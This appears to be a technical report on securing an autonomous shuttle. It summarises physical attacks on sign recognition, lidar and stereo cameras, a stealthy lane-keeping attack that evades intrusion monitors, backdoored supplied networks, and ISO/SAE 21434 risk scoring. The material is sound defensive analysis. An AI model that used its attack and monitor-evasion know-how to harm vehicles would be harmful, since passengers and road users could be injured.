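Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks work on cars that people can buy. They used four car models from 2023 or 2024, all from leading brands in the United States. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed-limit signs, including one that could recognise both. The researchers recreated three attacks that hide a sign from the software and prepared each with two publicly available networks, giving 30 combinations of attack, network, car and sign.

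The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign and drove past it at 5 miles per hour, three times for every combination. The attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both of which involved stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6 per cent for attacks on unfamiliar networks. The published rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on every car, while one with a rate of only 18.9 per cent was among the two successes.

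The researchers found that some cars store the signs they recognise, which is one likely reason for the low overall rate. They placed a sign in front of a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove on. Three of the four cars still had the sign and its position in memory. An attack that hides a sign from such a car must work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign, while an attack that creates a false sign needs to work only once.

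If a car has five independent chances to recognise a sign as it approaches, an attack that hides the sign 80 per cent of the time at each chance will hide it for the whole approach only 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). A false sign that fools the car 20 per cent of the time at each chance will fool it at least once in 67 per cent of approaches (1 − 0.8⁵). When Wang and colleagues recalculated one attack's results to account for the car's memory, its average success rate fell from 56.8 to 6.6 per cent, even with white-box access.

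However, memory can't be the whole explanation, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed in two combinations had it. Differences between the public networks and the manufacturers' secret ones probably matter too, and an attacker with white-box access wouldn't face that obstacle. The experiment also provides little evidence about rain, darkness or normal driving speeds. It suggests that stickers copied from a research paper will usually fail against the shuttle, but a well-informed attacker might still succeed.

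### Lidar spoofing at driving speed

A lidar spoofer sends laser pulses that make the sensor report false points or lose real ones. Earlier demonstrations worked at up to 15 metres against stationary or slow-moving vehicles. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses and can recognise their own pulses by the interval between them, a technique called pulse fingerprinting. Both features obstruct spoofing, although manufacturers introduced them to prevent interference between lidars.

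For *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside device that automatically tracks a lidar up to 110 metres away. They tested whether the device could hide a pedestrian standing two metres from the lane. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof along a private road at 10 to 60 kilometres per hour, four times at each speed.

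Against a newer lidar without fingerprinting, at 60 kilometres per hour, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which the paper gives as the braking distance at that speed. The attack was less effective at closer range. At 20 kilometres per hour, the shuttle's speed, it succeeded 76 per cent of the time between 10 and 20 metres. The shuttle needs about 6 metres to stop, so it might still brake in time if its software responded to the few scans in which the pedestrian appeared.

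The older attack removed at most about 20 per cent of the points from two lidars with pulse fingerprinting. An adapted version, which uses knowledge of when the sensor scans each area, removed 96 to 100 per cent in static tests. In driving tests, there is strong evidence that the adapted version works beyond 50 metres, where the detector always found the pedestrian without the attack and never with it. Between 20 and 30 metres at the highest speed, the attack's success rate was 50 per cent, but the detector found the pedestrian only 49 per cent of the time without an attack, so these figures show no clear effect.

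The researchers also attacked a self-driving vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped 7 metres from an inflatable car without the attack, but drove into the car at up to 5 kilometres per hour with it. In a separate test at up to 15 kilometres per hour, the vehicle stopped for a wall that did not exist. It had an older lidar and detected objects by grouping nearby points, so the crash is good evidence about lidar-only systems but much weaker evidence about the shuttle, which also has cameras. Sato and colleagues argue that sensor fusion is far from a sufficient defence, but they did not test it.

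Electromagnetic interference, like lasers, can disturb lidar sensors. Researchers used it on five commercial lidars to add points, remove them or even switch the sensor off, according to an abstract in Security Boulevard's *PhantomLiDAR Cross Modality Signal Injection Attacks Against LiDAR* (2025).

### When a brief attack is enough

Safeguards for when a vehicle misses an object may do little when it detects one that isn't there. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) studied stereo cameras, which estimate distance by matching details between two images. Simple repeating patterns can disrupt this matching without sophisticated machine learning. On one commercial camera, the researchers made obstacles appear up to 20 metres further away or 12 metres closer.

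In a driving test, an attack lasting half a second triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving system. In simulations, the attack could work at up to 40 kilometres per hour, twice the shuttle's speed. The researchers also found that a model combining stereo cameras with lidar was vulnerable. An attack that works in 5 per cent of frames is poor at hiding a pedestrian, but it might still cause braking that throws standing passengers to the floor. The shuttle's team should therefore test for unnecessary braking separately from missed pedestrians.

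Such tests can injure people, so the team needs a closed site and someone who can stop the vehicle independently. For *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the researchers got permission to use closed roads in an industrial park. One person operated the vehicle, another held a remote emergency brake and watched for pedestrians and traffic, and a third managed the attack equipment.

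### What a run of failed attacks proves

Suppose the team drives past an altered sign 30 times and the shuttle reads it correctly each time. If the attack's true success rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the results, is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 30 failed attempts, the upper bound is therefore about 10 per cent.

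| Attempts without a success | Approximate bound (3/n) | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Not usable | 63% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% |

In the test of commercial cars, three failures in a row prove little about a single combination, because an attack that worked 60 per cent of the time could produce them. Wang and colleagues doubt that a few more runs would change their results, partly because each approach already gives the car several chances to recognise the sign. But the car sees the same print in the same afternoon light each time, so those chances are not independent. The researchers stopped at three runs because 30 per test would have taken at least ten hours, and the light would have changed.

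The shuttle's team faces the same problem when it counts frames. Ten drives with 300 frames each are closer to ten trials than to 3,000. Even 300 independent drives may not be enough. If ten shuttles each pass the sign 30 times a day, an attack that succeeds 1 per cent of the time causes about three misreadings a day.

The rule also assumes that the inputs in service resemble those in the test. This is reasonable for dirt or snow on a sign, which doesn't change in response to test results, but an attacker can keep searching until something works. If the team tries 300 random sticker designs and all of them fail, it's still quite possible that one design in 200 works. If so, an attacker who tried 500 designs on a stolen copy of the network would have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker would then print that design, and the team's 1 per cent bound would not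 limit how often it succeeds.

Attackers can adapt to defences in the same way, as the improved lidar attack shows. In *Adversarial Background*, Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues spread their pattern across the whole scene to get around ObjectSeeker, a defence against adversarial patches. In simulation, the pattern reduced the share of people the network detected by 43 percentage points without the defence and by 35 with it.

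For deliberate attacks, the team should therefore replace random trials with a search for the worst case, and record how hard it searched. The people who estimate the risk learn more from "No success after two weeks of white-box attacks on 20 processors, with stickers covering up to a fifth of the sign" than from "300 tests passed". They also need to know which version of the network the team attacked.

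## Estimating the risk of each attack

The shuttle's team can't give every threat on its list the same attention, so it assigns each one a risk value from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). Under ISO/SAE 21434, this value depends on the impact rating (how severe the damage would be) and the attack feasibility rating (how easy the attack is to carry out).

Merola, Bernardeschi and Lami (2024) explain in *A Risk Assessment Framework Based on Fuzzy Logic for Automotive Systems* that safety engineers usually multiply the severity of a hazard by its frequency. The security standard replaces frequency with the effort an attack requires, because an attacker chooses when to act.

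### Rating the harm

Analysts rate each damage scenario in four categories.

| Rating | Safety | Operation | Finance | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Death, or injuries that the person may not survive | Loss of a core vehicle function | A loss the road user may never recover from | Highly sensitive data that others can easily link to a person |
| Major | Serious injuries that the person will probably survive | Loss of an important function | A substantial loss the road user can recover from | Sensitive data that others can easily link to a person |
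| Moderate | Light or moderate injuries | Partial loss of a function | An inconvenient loss | Sensitive data that is hard to link to a person |
| Negligible | No injuries | No noticeable effect | No noticeable loss | No noticeable effect |

The safety levels come from ISO 26262, so the safety and security teams can use the same levels. The standard also allows an organisation to add impact categories for its own assets, as Breier and Hou note.

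If an altered stop sign leads to a collision with a cyclist, the safety impact is severe because the cyclist may die. The team might rate the operational impact as major, the financial impact as moderate and the privacy impact as negligible. The standard sets no weights for combining these categories. An average would rate a possible death halfway between moderate and major, so it is better to calculate a risk value for each category or use the highest rating. At this stage, a crude attack and a sophisticated one that cause the same collision receive the same impact rating.

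### Rating the ease of the attack

The standard gives three example methods for rating feasibility. The most detailed one adds up points for five factors, and more points mean a harder attack. Breier and Hou list the standard's example values.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to a month 4; up to six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several experts 8 |
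| Knowledge of the item | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke items 9 |

A sum of 0 to 13 makes the feasibility high, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Knowledge of the item depends on how closely the manufacturer guards the information the attacker needs. The window of opportunity is the access the attacker needs, such as a few minutes at a road sign or a night with a parked shuttle. The team has to rate the whole attack path, including any break-in before the final step.

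### Combining the two ratings

The standard does not prescribe how to combine impact and feasibility, but it gives two examples. One is a matrix, which Merola and colleagues reproduce. The other is the formula R = 1 + I × F, where I is impact and F is feasibility. I and F usually each take the value 0, 1, 1.5 or 2, from the lowest level to the highest. The table shows the matrix, with the formula's result in brackets where it differs.

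| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 (1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 (2.5) | 3 (3.25) | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 (2.5) | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two methods differ in four of the 16 cells. Risk values are whole numbers, so a team that uses the formula has to decide whether to round 2.5 to 2 or 3. This can matter because, in Breier and Hou's experience, organisations commonly reduce risks of 3 and above and accept lower ones.

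The most important difference is in the cell for severe impact and very low feasibility. The formula multiplies by zero there, so a nearly impossible attack that could kill people has the same risk value as one that harms nobody. The matrix gives these attacks different values. The team should choose one method before it starts scoring, or it may be tempted to pick whichever gives the more convenient result.

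### Two scores for one altered sign

Suppose two analysts rate the risk from the stickers on the stop sign. They agree that the impact is severe and that the attacker needs only public knowledge, a few minutes at the sign, a computer and a printer. But they disagree about how much skill and time the attacker needs. The figures are illustrative.

| Factor | Optimistic analyst | Pessimistic analyst |
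|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Five months: 17 | Five days: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Sum | 24 | 5 |
| Feasibility | Low | High |
| Risk value | 3 | 5 |

Most of the gap comes from elapsed time. If the optimistic analyst reduced her estimate from five months to four weeks and changed nothing else, the sum would fall from 24 to 11 and the risk would rise to 5. The points for time jump from 4 to 17 once an attack takes more than a month, an increase almost as wide as the whole band for high feasibility. If she instead decided that the attacker needed restricted information, the sum would rise to 27, and the risk would be 2 by the matrix and 1 by the formula.

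Test results can narrow the range slightly. Wang and colleagues found that published sign attacks mostly fail on commercial cars, which suggests that five days may be too short. If the team's own white-box attacks found nothing in two weeks, that supports the 4 points for up to a month but not the 17 points for longer. The team should record a risk of "3 to 5, depending on whether the attack takes more than a month". An average of 4 would hide the disagreement and match neither analyst's view.

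### A lane-keeping attack that monitors barely notice

None of the five factors covers how likely the vehicle is to detect the attack. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) examines the effect of this omission. In its simulation, a small electric vehicle travels at 20 kilometres per hour, the same speed as the shuttle, and a controller steers it using messages that report its position in the lane. The attacker is already on the onboard network and falsifies these messages during a lane change, for the last 9.6 seconds of a 12-second run.

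One version of the attack uses only recordings of normal network traffic, while another uses confidential design data about the vehicle and its controller. The researchers compared both with five cruder attacks and averaged the results over three runs. They used seven monitors to detect attacks: five trained intrusion detection systems, a statistical check on the reported position, and a liveness monitor that raises an alarm when messages stop. They set each monitor to raise false alarms on 1 per cent of normal samples.

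| Attack | Largest departure | Time outside the lane | Highest alarm rate of any monitor | Points | Risk value R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealthy, from recorded traffic | 1.27 m | 9.22 s | 2.4% | 8 | 5 |
| Stealthy, with design data | 1.25 m | 9.20 s | 2.2% | 21 | 3 |
| Withholding the position (denial of service) | 1.02 m | 1.02 s | 100% | 1 | 5 |
| Random values | 24.88 m | 9.01 s | 99.9% | 1 | 5 |
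| Replayed values | 23.17 m | 6.36 s | 79.2% | 8 | 5 |
| Frozen value | 63.95 m | 8.96 s | 66.2% | 1 | 5 |
| Added noise | 0.16 m | 0 s | 32.4% | 1 | 1 |

The vehicle leaves its lane when it deviates by more than 0.9 metres. The paper's text gives slightly different figures for the attack based on recorded traffic, 1.25 metres and 9.21 seconds, but with either set of figures the attacker gained almost nothing from the design data. The real vehicle was outside its lane for nearly the whole attack, while its reported position stayed inside.

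The two attacks differ widely in feasibility. The attack with design data scores 7 points for confidential knowledge, 6 for expertise, 4 for time and 4 for the window of opportunity. Its total of 21 means low feasibility and a risk of 3. The attack with recordings scores no points for knowledge, 3 for expertise, 1 for time and the same 4 for the window. Its total of 8 means high feasibility and a risk of 5. A team that assumed a stealthy attack requires secret design data would therefore have underestimated the risk.

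However, the 8 points don't include the effort of breaking into the vehicle. ud din and Ahmed assume that the attacker can already read and change messages, and that the network does not authenticate those messages. If a remote attacker needed two months to get that far, elapsed time would add 17 points instead of 1. The sum would then be 24, and the risk 3. The experiment is good evidence that a stealthy attack can work without design data. But because it simulates only one manoeuvre on one simplified vehicle, it tells us little about how easily someone could attack the shuttle.

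### Adding detection to the risk formula

In the results above, the attack that hardly triggers an alarm has the same risk value of 5 as four attacks that at least one monitor easily detects. ud din and Ahmed propose a formula that separates them:

R = 1 + I × F × E

E, the evasion factor, is the share of attacked samples that the best monitor fails to flag, or 1 minus the highest alarm rate. For the stealthy attack from recorded traffic, E is about 0.98, and I and F are both 2, so the risk is about 4.9. The version with design data scores 2.96, the frozen value 2.35, the replayed values 1.83 and the random values 1.01. Withholding the position scores 1.00, the lowest possible risk. The researchers devised the formula as an extension to the standard.

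The result for withholding the position shows a flaw in the formula. Detection reduces the risk only if a response arrives in time to prevent the harm, and in the simulation the alarms triggered no response. The liveness monitor detected the withheld position immediately, but the vehicle still left its lane for about a second, in which it would have travelled more than five metres. Random values triggered an alarm in nearly every sample and still took the vehicle almost 25 metres off course.

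The team could allow for this by replacing E with 1 − D × T, where D is the chance of detecting the attack and T is the chance that the response then prevents the harm. For withheld position messages, D is 1. If the response never arrives in time, the risk remains 5. If the shuttle reaches a safe state in half the cases, the risk is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The team can measure T by running the attack on a test vehicle and checking how often the vehicle stops before it leaves the lane.

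The share of flagged samples is also a poor measure of how quickly a monitor raises an alarm. The simulation produced a thousand samples a second, so a monitor that flagged only two-thirds of them could still react very quickly. Stopping is also not always safe. If an attacker jams the satellite signal to make the shuttle stop on a level crossing, a quick alarm that triggers an automatic stop produces the result they wanted.

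The severity ratings are also sensitive to small differences in how long the vehicle is outside its lane. The researchers rate a departure of less than one second as major and a longer one as severe. The attack that withheld the position left the vehicle outside its lane for 1.02 seconds, so a slightly shorter departure would have lowered the attack's ordinary risk value from 5 to 4.

### How risky are published camera attacks?

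In a survey, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich and Clemson University apply the standard's method to published research on camera attacks. The text mentions 35 attack papers, but the results table has ratings for 38. They class risks of 1 and 2 as low, 3 as medium, and 4 and 5 as high.

| Where the attack takes effect | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical world, such as an object or a light | 6 | 3 | 5 |
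| Lens or image sensor | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Image processing before the network | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Perception or driving software | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 12 | 13 |

According to the survey, attacks on the later processing steps generally do more harm but are often harder to carry out, because many require the attacker to break into a computer first. The high-risk physical attacks don't require the attacker to know how the camera system works, and two need only standard equipment.

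The even split between low, medium and high is less informative than it looks, because Kühr and colleagues changed the method. They rate only safety and operational impact, and add a criterion for whether the attacker can control the result. They also leave out elapsed time, because they consider it misleading for attacks that exploit hardware characteristics. Without elapsed time, the optimistic analyst's score for the altered sign would fall from 24 to 7, raising the feasibility from low to high. The survey may therefore overrate attacks that take months to develop.

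Other choices may underrate attacks. The survey adds 11 points when researchers had white-box access, which helps explain why one sticker attack has a risk of only 2. A real attacker might not need that access if stickers developed on a similar public network also work on the target. The survey also bases the window of opportunity on the distance in the original experiment. That distance may reflect the researchers' equipment more than the limits of the attack, as the later long-range lidar spoofer showed.

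The survey's risk calculation also has problems. The printed formula rounds before it multiplies by five, so it can only produce a risk of 1 or 5. Rounding after multiplying gives the survey's matrix, but two cells in that matrix are 1 where the standard has 2: severe impact with very low feasibility, and moderate impact with low feasibility. The shuttle's team can use the survey to find attacks it has overlooked, but should calculate its own scores.

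### FRAME and DREAD

The points in the standard measure an attacker's effort but not how often the attack works. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) includes both. The owner of a machine-learning system answers a questionnaire about the system and a particular attacker, and FRAME's software then ranks attacks on a scale from 0 to 10.

For each attack, FRAME multiplies scores between 0 and 1 for the conditions the attacker needs, such as the ability to alter training data. It takes the logarithm of the product and rescales it so that the easiest attack on the list gets 1 and the hardest gets 0. It then multiplies this feasibility score by a success rate from published research to get the likelihood L. If an attack can be digital or physical, the combined likelihood is 1 − (1 − L for digital) × (1 − L for physical). The final score is 10 × L × I, where I is an impact score based on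 the owner's answers.

The score depends heavily on which published success rate the team uses. Suppose the altered sign has a feasibility of 0.7 and an impact of 0.9, and that only the physical attack is possible. The sign scores 3.3 with the average success rate of 51.6 per cent that earlier papers reported for unfamiliar networks, but 0.4 with the 6.7 per cent that Wang and colleagues measured on commercial cars. The feasibility and impact are illustrative, but the gap is large enough that the team should use results from its own shuttle if it has them.

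Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six systems, including an email security filter and a satellite communication system, but none was a vehicle. Three experts rated FRAME's accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. They saw its rankings first, which may have influenced them, so their ratings are weaker evidence than a comparison with rankings they had made independently. A language model extracted the success rates from research papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8 out of 1.

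The printed impact formula needs correcting. It multiplies together 1 minus each impact score, so the result gets smaller as the harm gets worse, which is the opposite of what the text describes. For example, impacts of 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.1. Subtracting that product from 1 would give 0.9, which fits the description.

FRAME also updates scores after the owner adds a defence. In one example, the researchers multiply a score of 5.984 by the attack's remaining success rate of 30 per cent and get 1.795. But the original score already included a success rate, so this method can make a defence look more effective than it is. If the original rate had been 60 per cent, the defence would have halved it, and the new score should be about 3. Adding a new attack to the list can also change the scores of the existing ones, because FRAME adjusts each attack's feasibility relative to the others.

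DREAD is simpler. It averages five scores: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Wong Paz and colleagues used it to rate their 42 threats to autonomous vehicles, with scores from 1 to 4.

| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the environment | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.8 |
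| Adversarial visual input | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Machine-learning tampering | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Poisoning the decision model | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.8 |

An altered road sign could belong in either of the first two rows of the table, and a poisoned network in either of the last two. The choice of label alone can change the score by a point or more on a four-point scale. Some averages are also wrong. The scores for a buffer overflow in the modem average 3.2, but the table gives 2.6. Artificial snow and artificial rain have the same five scores but different averages.

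Even when calculated correctly, a DREAD score can understate serious harm because damage makes up only a fifth of the average. In the study, a cloud data breach and an adversarial image both score 3.8, although only the image is likely to make a vehicle crash. DREAD may help a team start a discussion, but it is a poor basis for deciding which safety risks to accept. The standard's matrix shows impact separately, and the success rates used in FRAME are a helpful addition if the team measures them itself.

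### Why analysts disagree

Analysts who follow the same standard can reach different results because the standard allows several methods. One alternative to the points system rates feasibility only by the attacker's position: high for an attack over a network, medium from nearby, low with local access and very low with physical access. Another uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scale for software flaws. It multiplies four numbers for the attacker's position, the complexity of the attack, the privileges it requires and any user action it needs. Breier and Hou show that the highest possible CVSS result for physical access is 0.91. Anything up to 1.05 counts as very low, so this method also gives every attack that requires physical access a very low rating.

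Both alternatives therefore rate the feasibility of every attack that needs physical access as very low, even if the attacker only has to plug a cable into an open port. They are hard to apply to an altered sign, because the attacker touches the sign but never the shuttle. The matrix gives a risk of 2 if the team counts this as physical access, and 4 if it counts the sign as nearby, which makes feasibility medium.

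The points system leaves more to judgement. Breier and Hou cite industry criticism that its results are inconsistent and often unrealistic, partly because analysts interpret the window of opportunity very differently. They show that one hardware attack, which disturbs a chip while it checks its software, can receive any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on the attacker. The points add up to 27 for the first person to develop the attack. For someone who copies the published method, they add up to 11 for the vehicle's owner, 15 for a workshop employee and 21 for a stranger with brief access. If the impact is major, the risk value ranges from 1 to 4.

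Automation changes the source of the disagreement but does not remove it. Marques and colleagues, who take their ratings from the CAPEC catalogue, calculate a risk of 3 for the counterfeit headlamp signal, whereas the standard's own example has 4. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, describe DefenseWeaver, a tool in which several language-model agents build attack trees and rate the risks. They argue that human analysts produce inconsistent results because of bias, subjective assumptions and overlooked details. In four vehicle projects, the tool found 11 attack paths that testers then confirmed. This is good evidence that the tool can find real attacks, but it does not show that the feasibility ratings are right, because a successful test does not establish how long the attack would take a criminal.

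Merola and colleagues address the sharp boundaries between ratings in the points system, where a score of 13 means high feasibility and 14 means medium. Their method uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories, and gives a risk on a continuous scale together with its spread. On an example from the standard, the results agreed with those of the usual method. The spread is useful when a score lies near a boundary, but analysts can't use it to check whether they have misjudged the attacker, because it comes from the categories they defined.

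For the shuttle, two people should rate each threat separately and compare their points factor by factor before they look at the risk values. An engineer can run a test if they disagree about elapsed time, and the operator can tell them how long a shuttle stands unattended if they disagree about the window of opportunity. Where there is no evidence, Breier and Hou recommend giving the design no credit for resisting the attack. In their example, a cryptographic key has a risk of 5 until the supplier provides a relevant security evaluation, after which the risk falls to 2. They developed this rule for attacks on hardware, but it also suits a neural network whose resistance nobody has tested.

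### Attacks that reach a whole fleet

The impact rating does not increase with the number of vehicles. One death is already severe, so an attack that could cause a hundred deaths has the same rating.

If the team worked down its list by risk value alone, it might never get to the theft of the shuttle's signing key. The shortest route in the attack tree took 45 working days, which scores 17 points. If the team adds 6 for expertise, 7 for confidential knowledge and 10 for a difficult window of opportunity, the total is 40 and feasibility is very low. The risk is then 2 by the matrix and 1 by the formula, even though the attacker could make every shuttle miss obstacles on the same day. The altered sign has a risk of 3 to 5 but affects one junction.

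Breier and Hou treat an attack as having extended leverage if its result works on other vehicles, or if it defeats a check that other protections depend on. They leave the impact rating of such an attack unchanged but require stronger evidence that the design resists it. If the impact is major or severe, they require a test on realistic hardware. They also assume that the attacker can buy a vehicle or spare part of the same type and work on it without a time limit. For example, a thief could extract the trained weights from a scrapped shuttle, and every shuttle carries the same network.

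The team can record in a separate column whether each attack would reach one junction, one shuttle or the whole fleet. It should report any attack with severe impact and fleet-wide reach to management, even if the risk value is 1 or 2. The manufacturer can also reduce an attack's reach by giving each shuttle its own key for onboard messages, so that someone who extracts one key can attack only one vehicle.

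### Scores that age

A risk value reflects how much effort an attack takes at the time of the rating, but a vehicle may stay in service for well over a decade. An attack can become more feasible during that time without any change to the vehicle. The hardware attack that took its first developer up to six months takes up to a week once someone has published the method. For the vehicle's owner, that reduces the sum from 27 to 11 and raises feasibility from very low to high. Breier and Hou therefore recommend rating an attack by the effort needed to copy the method, even if nobody has published it yet.

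AI tools can have a similar effect by reducing the time and skill an attacker needs. Suppose the team estimates that an expert would need five months to enter the shuttles through the operator's remote service. The attack scores 17 points for time, 6 for expertise and 3 for restricted knowledge, a total of 26. In the matrix, this total gives a risk of 2 for a severe impact. If a new tool lets a proficient attacker do the same in three weeks, the total falls to 10 and the risk rises to 5. These numbers are illustrative, but a change of this size could happen between two annual reviews.

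The team should record each score with its date, the version of the network, the attacker's assumed tools, and the evidence for each factor. The team should also note how far the sum is from the next boundary. At 20 points, losing one point raises feasibility from low to medium, while a sum of 40 can fall much further before the rating changes.

The team should repeat its ratings whenever it reviews the threat list, and also when someone steals the weights, the manufacturer retrains the network, or an incident shows that an attack was easier than expected. A year without a detected attack is not a reason to lower the rating, because it may only mean that nobody tried the attack or that nobody noticed it.

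## Choosing protective measures

Once each threat has a risk value, the shuttle's team can choose among the four options in ISO/SAE 21434: avoid the risk, reduce it, share it or retain it.

Avoiding a risk means removing whatever creates it. If an attacker could jam the satellite signal and leave the shuttle stopped on a level crossing, the operator can choose a route with no level crossings. Reducing a risk means adding protection. Sharing a risk means passing some of the consequences to another company, such as an insurer, although insurance only pays for injuries and does not prevent them. Retaining a risk means accepting it as it is.

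If the team shares a risk, or retains one because of an assumption, it records its reasoning as a cybersecurity claim. The organisation can then monitor the claim, as Breier and Hou note. For example, the team might accept the risk from an open diagnostic port because staff lock the depot at night. If the operator starts parking shuttles in the street, the team has to reconsider that decision.

### From a risk value to a measure that someone can check

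When the team decides to reduce a risk, it first writes a cybersecurity goal, which describes what to protect. Engineers turn the goal into a requirement on the design, and then choose a measure that meets it. For the intruder who deletes a pedestrian from the list of detected objects, the entries might be:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk and decision | Up to 5; reduce |
| Goal | Nobody can alter the object list on its way to the planner |
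| Requirement | The planner rejects any list that has no valid authentication code or is more than 0.2 seconds old |
| Measure | The two computers create and check the codes with a secret key that is unique to each shuttle |
| Check | Testers send 10,000 forged, altered and repeated lists; the planner accepts none, and the shuttle stops safely |

This chain often ends at the goal. Medam and Quinelato (2026) point out in *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* that the standard doesn't require tracing a goal to a rule on a particular network device. Published methods mostly stop at goals, requirements or design patterns, so whoever installs the equipment has to work out the rest.

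Their own procedure goes as far as specifying rules. For each goal, the analyst asks what needs protection, who might request access to it, and whether a decision made in the network could enforce the goal. The analyst then places a rule on the path between the requester and the protected asset, adds a default that blocks unrecognised requests, and merges duplicates. Finally, the analyst checks that every rule traces back to a threat and that every goal has either a rule or a written reason for having none.

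Medam and Quinelato apply this procedure to the network of a car factory, where suppliers connect remotely to old industrial controllers. They derive 24 goals from 37 threats, then 23 network rules from those goals. The rules cover only 11 of the goals. They leave another 11 for future work, and two don't suit network rules, including one about which manufacturing records a supplier may read. The advantage of the procedure is that everyone can see which goals still lack rules. The example was worked out only on paper and doesn't rate how feasible the attacks are, so it is no evidence that the rules would stop an attacker.

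The shuttle's team could copy one of the rules, which has no equivalent in the standards the researchers checked. Each set of network rules must carry the version number of the risk analysis it is based on, and nobody can put the set into force unless that number matches the current version of the analysis. Without this check, the team could revise its threat list while the shuttles went on enforcing network rules based on the old one.

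### Protecting data and supplied models

Protection has to start before training. For each batch of recordings or labels, the manufacturer keeps a record of where the data came from, who changed it and when. It also computes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes) for every file and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. The training server rejects files that don't match the list. The manufacturer also signs the trained weights, and each shuttle checks the signature before loading them. RAND lists signing, verification and version control in every phase from design to operation, because a gap in one phase can undermine the whole system.

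A bill of materials lists everything that went into a product. For ordinary software, it includes the libraries and their versions. For a perception network, it should also include the datasets, the version of the labels, the pre-trained network and the training code. If someone steals a labelling contractor's password, the manufacturer can then look up which networks were trained on that contractor's labels and return to one that wasn't.

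A signature proves only that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it. In the umbrella attack, the manufacturer would have signed the false labels along with the correct ones. The labelling tool therefore also needs to log edits, and a second person should review them.

Signatures give even less protection against a dishonest supplier, who can sign a network that contains a backdoor. Similarly, experts consulted by the NIS Cooperation Group observed that existing rules don't adequately cover deliberately malicious updates, because the manufacturer itself verifies the content of its updates. The group recommends using several suppliers, and the European Commission's *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026) provides a common approach for EU countries. A second model supplier would be expensive for the shuttle's manufacturer, but engineers could then compare two networks on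 the same images, and a backdoor in one would probably be missing from the other.

### Adversarial training

During adversarial training, engineers alter images so that the network gives wrong outputs, then train it on those images with the correct labels. This adds no computation once the network is in service, but it usually reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 image classifiers trained to resist attacks with ordinarily trained models to measure how much accuracy the robust models lose on normal images. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the 30 robust models averaged 73.1 per cent accuracy on normal images, 8.5 percentage points below ordinary models of the same design. When an attacker could change each pixel value by at most 4 steps out of 255, their average accuracy fell to 46.7 per cent. The loss on normal images varied a lot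 between models, and one of the 30 slightly outperformed its ordinary counterpart.

These models classify whole photographs, so the figures may not apply to a network that finds pedestrians in a street. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested such detectors and found a smaller drop in performance. Training on altered stop signs lowered a standard detection score from 0.562 to 0.539. The protection extended only partly to traffic lights and cars, and hardly at all to people. The table shows how often patches added digitally to the images defeated three detectors.

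| Patch on | No defence | Trained on altered stop signs | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 70% | 15% | 18% |
| Person, rectangular patch | 69% | 68% | 17% |
| Person, square patch | 59% | 65% | 9% |
| Traffic light, wide patch | 73% | 48% | 20% |
| Car, patch in a fixed place | 91% | 61% | 25% |

If the shuttle's team trained only on altered signs, a patch on a person would work about as well as before.

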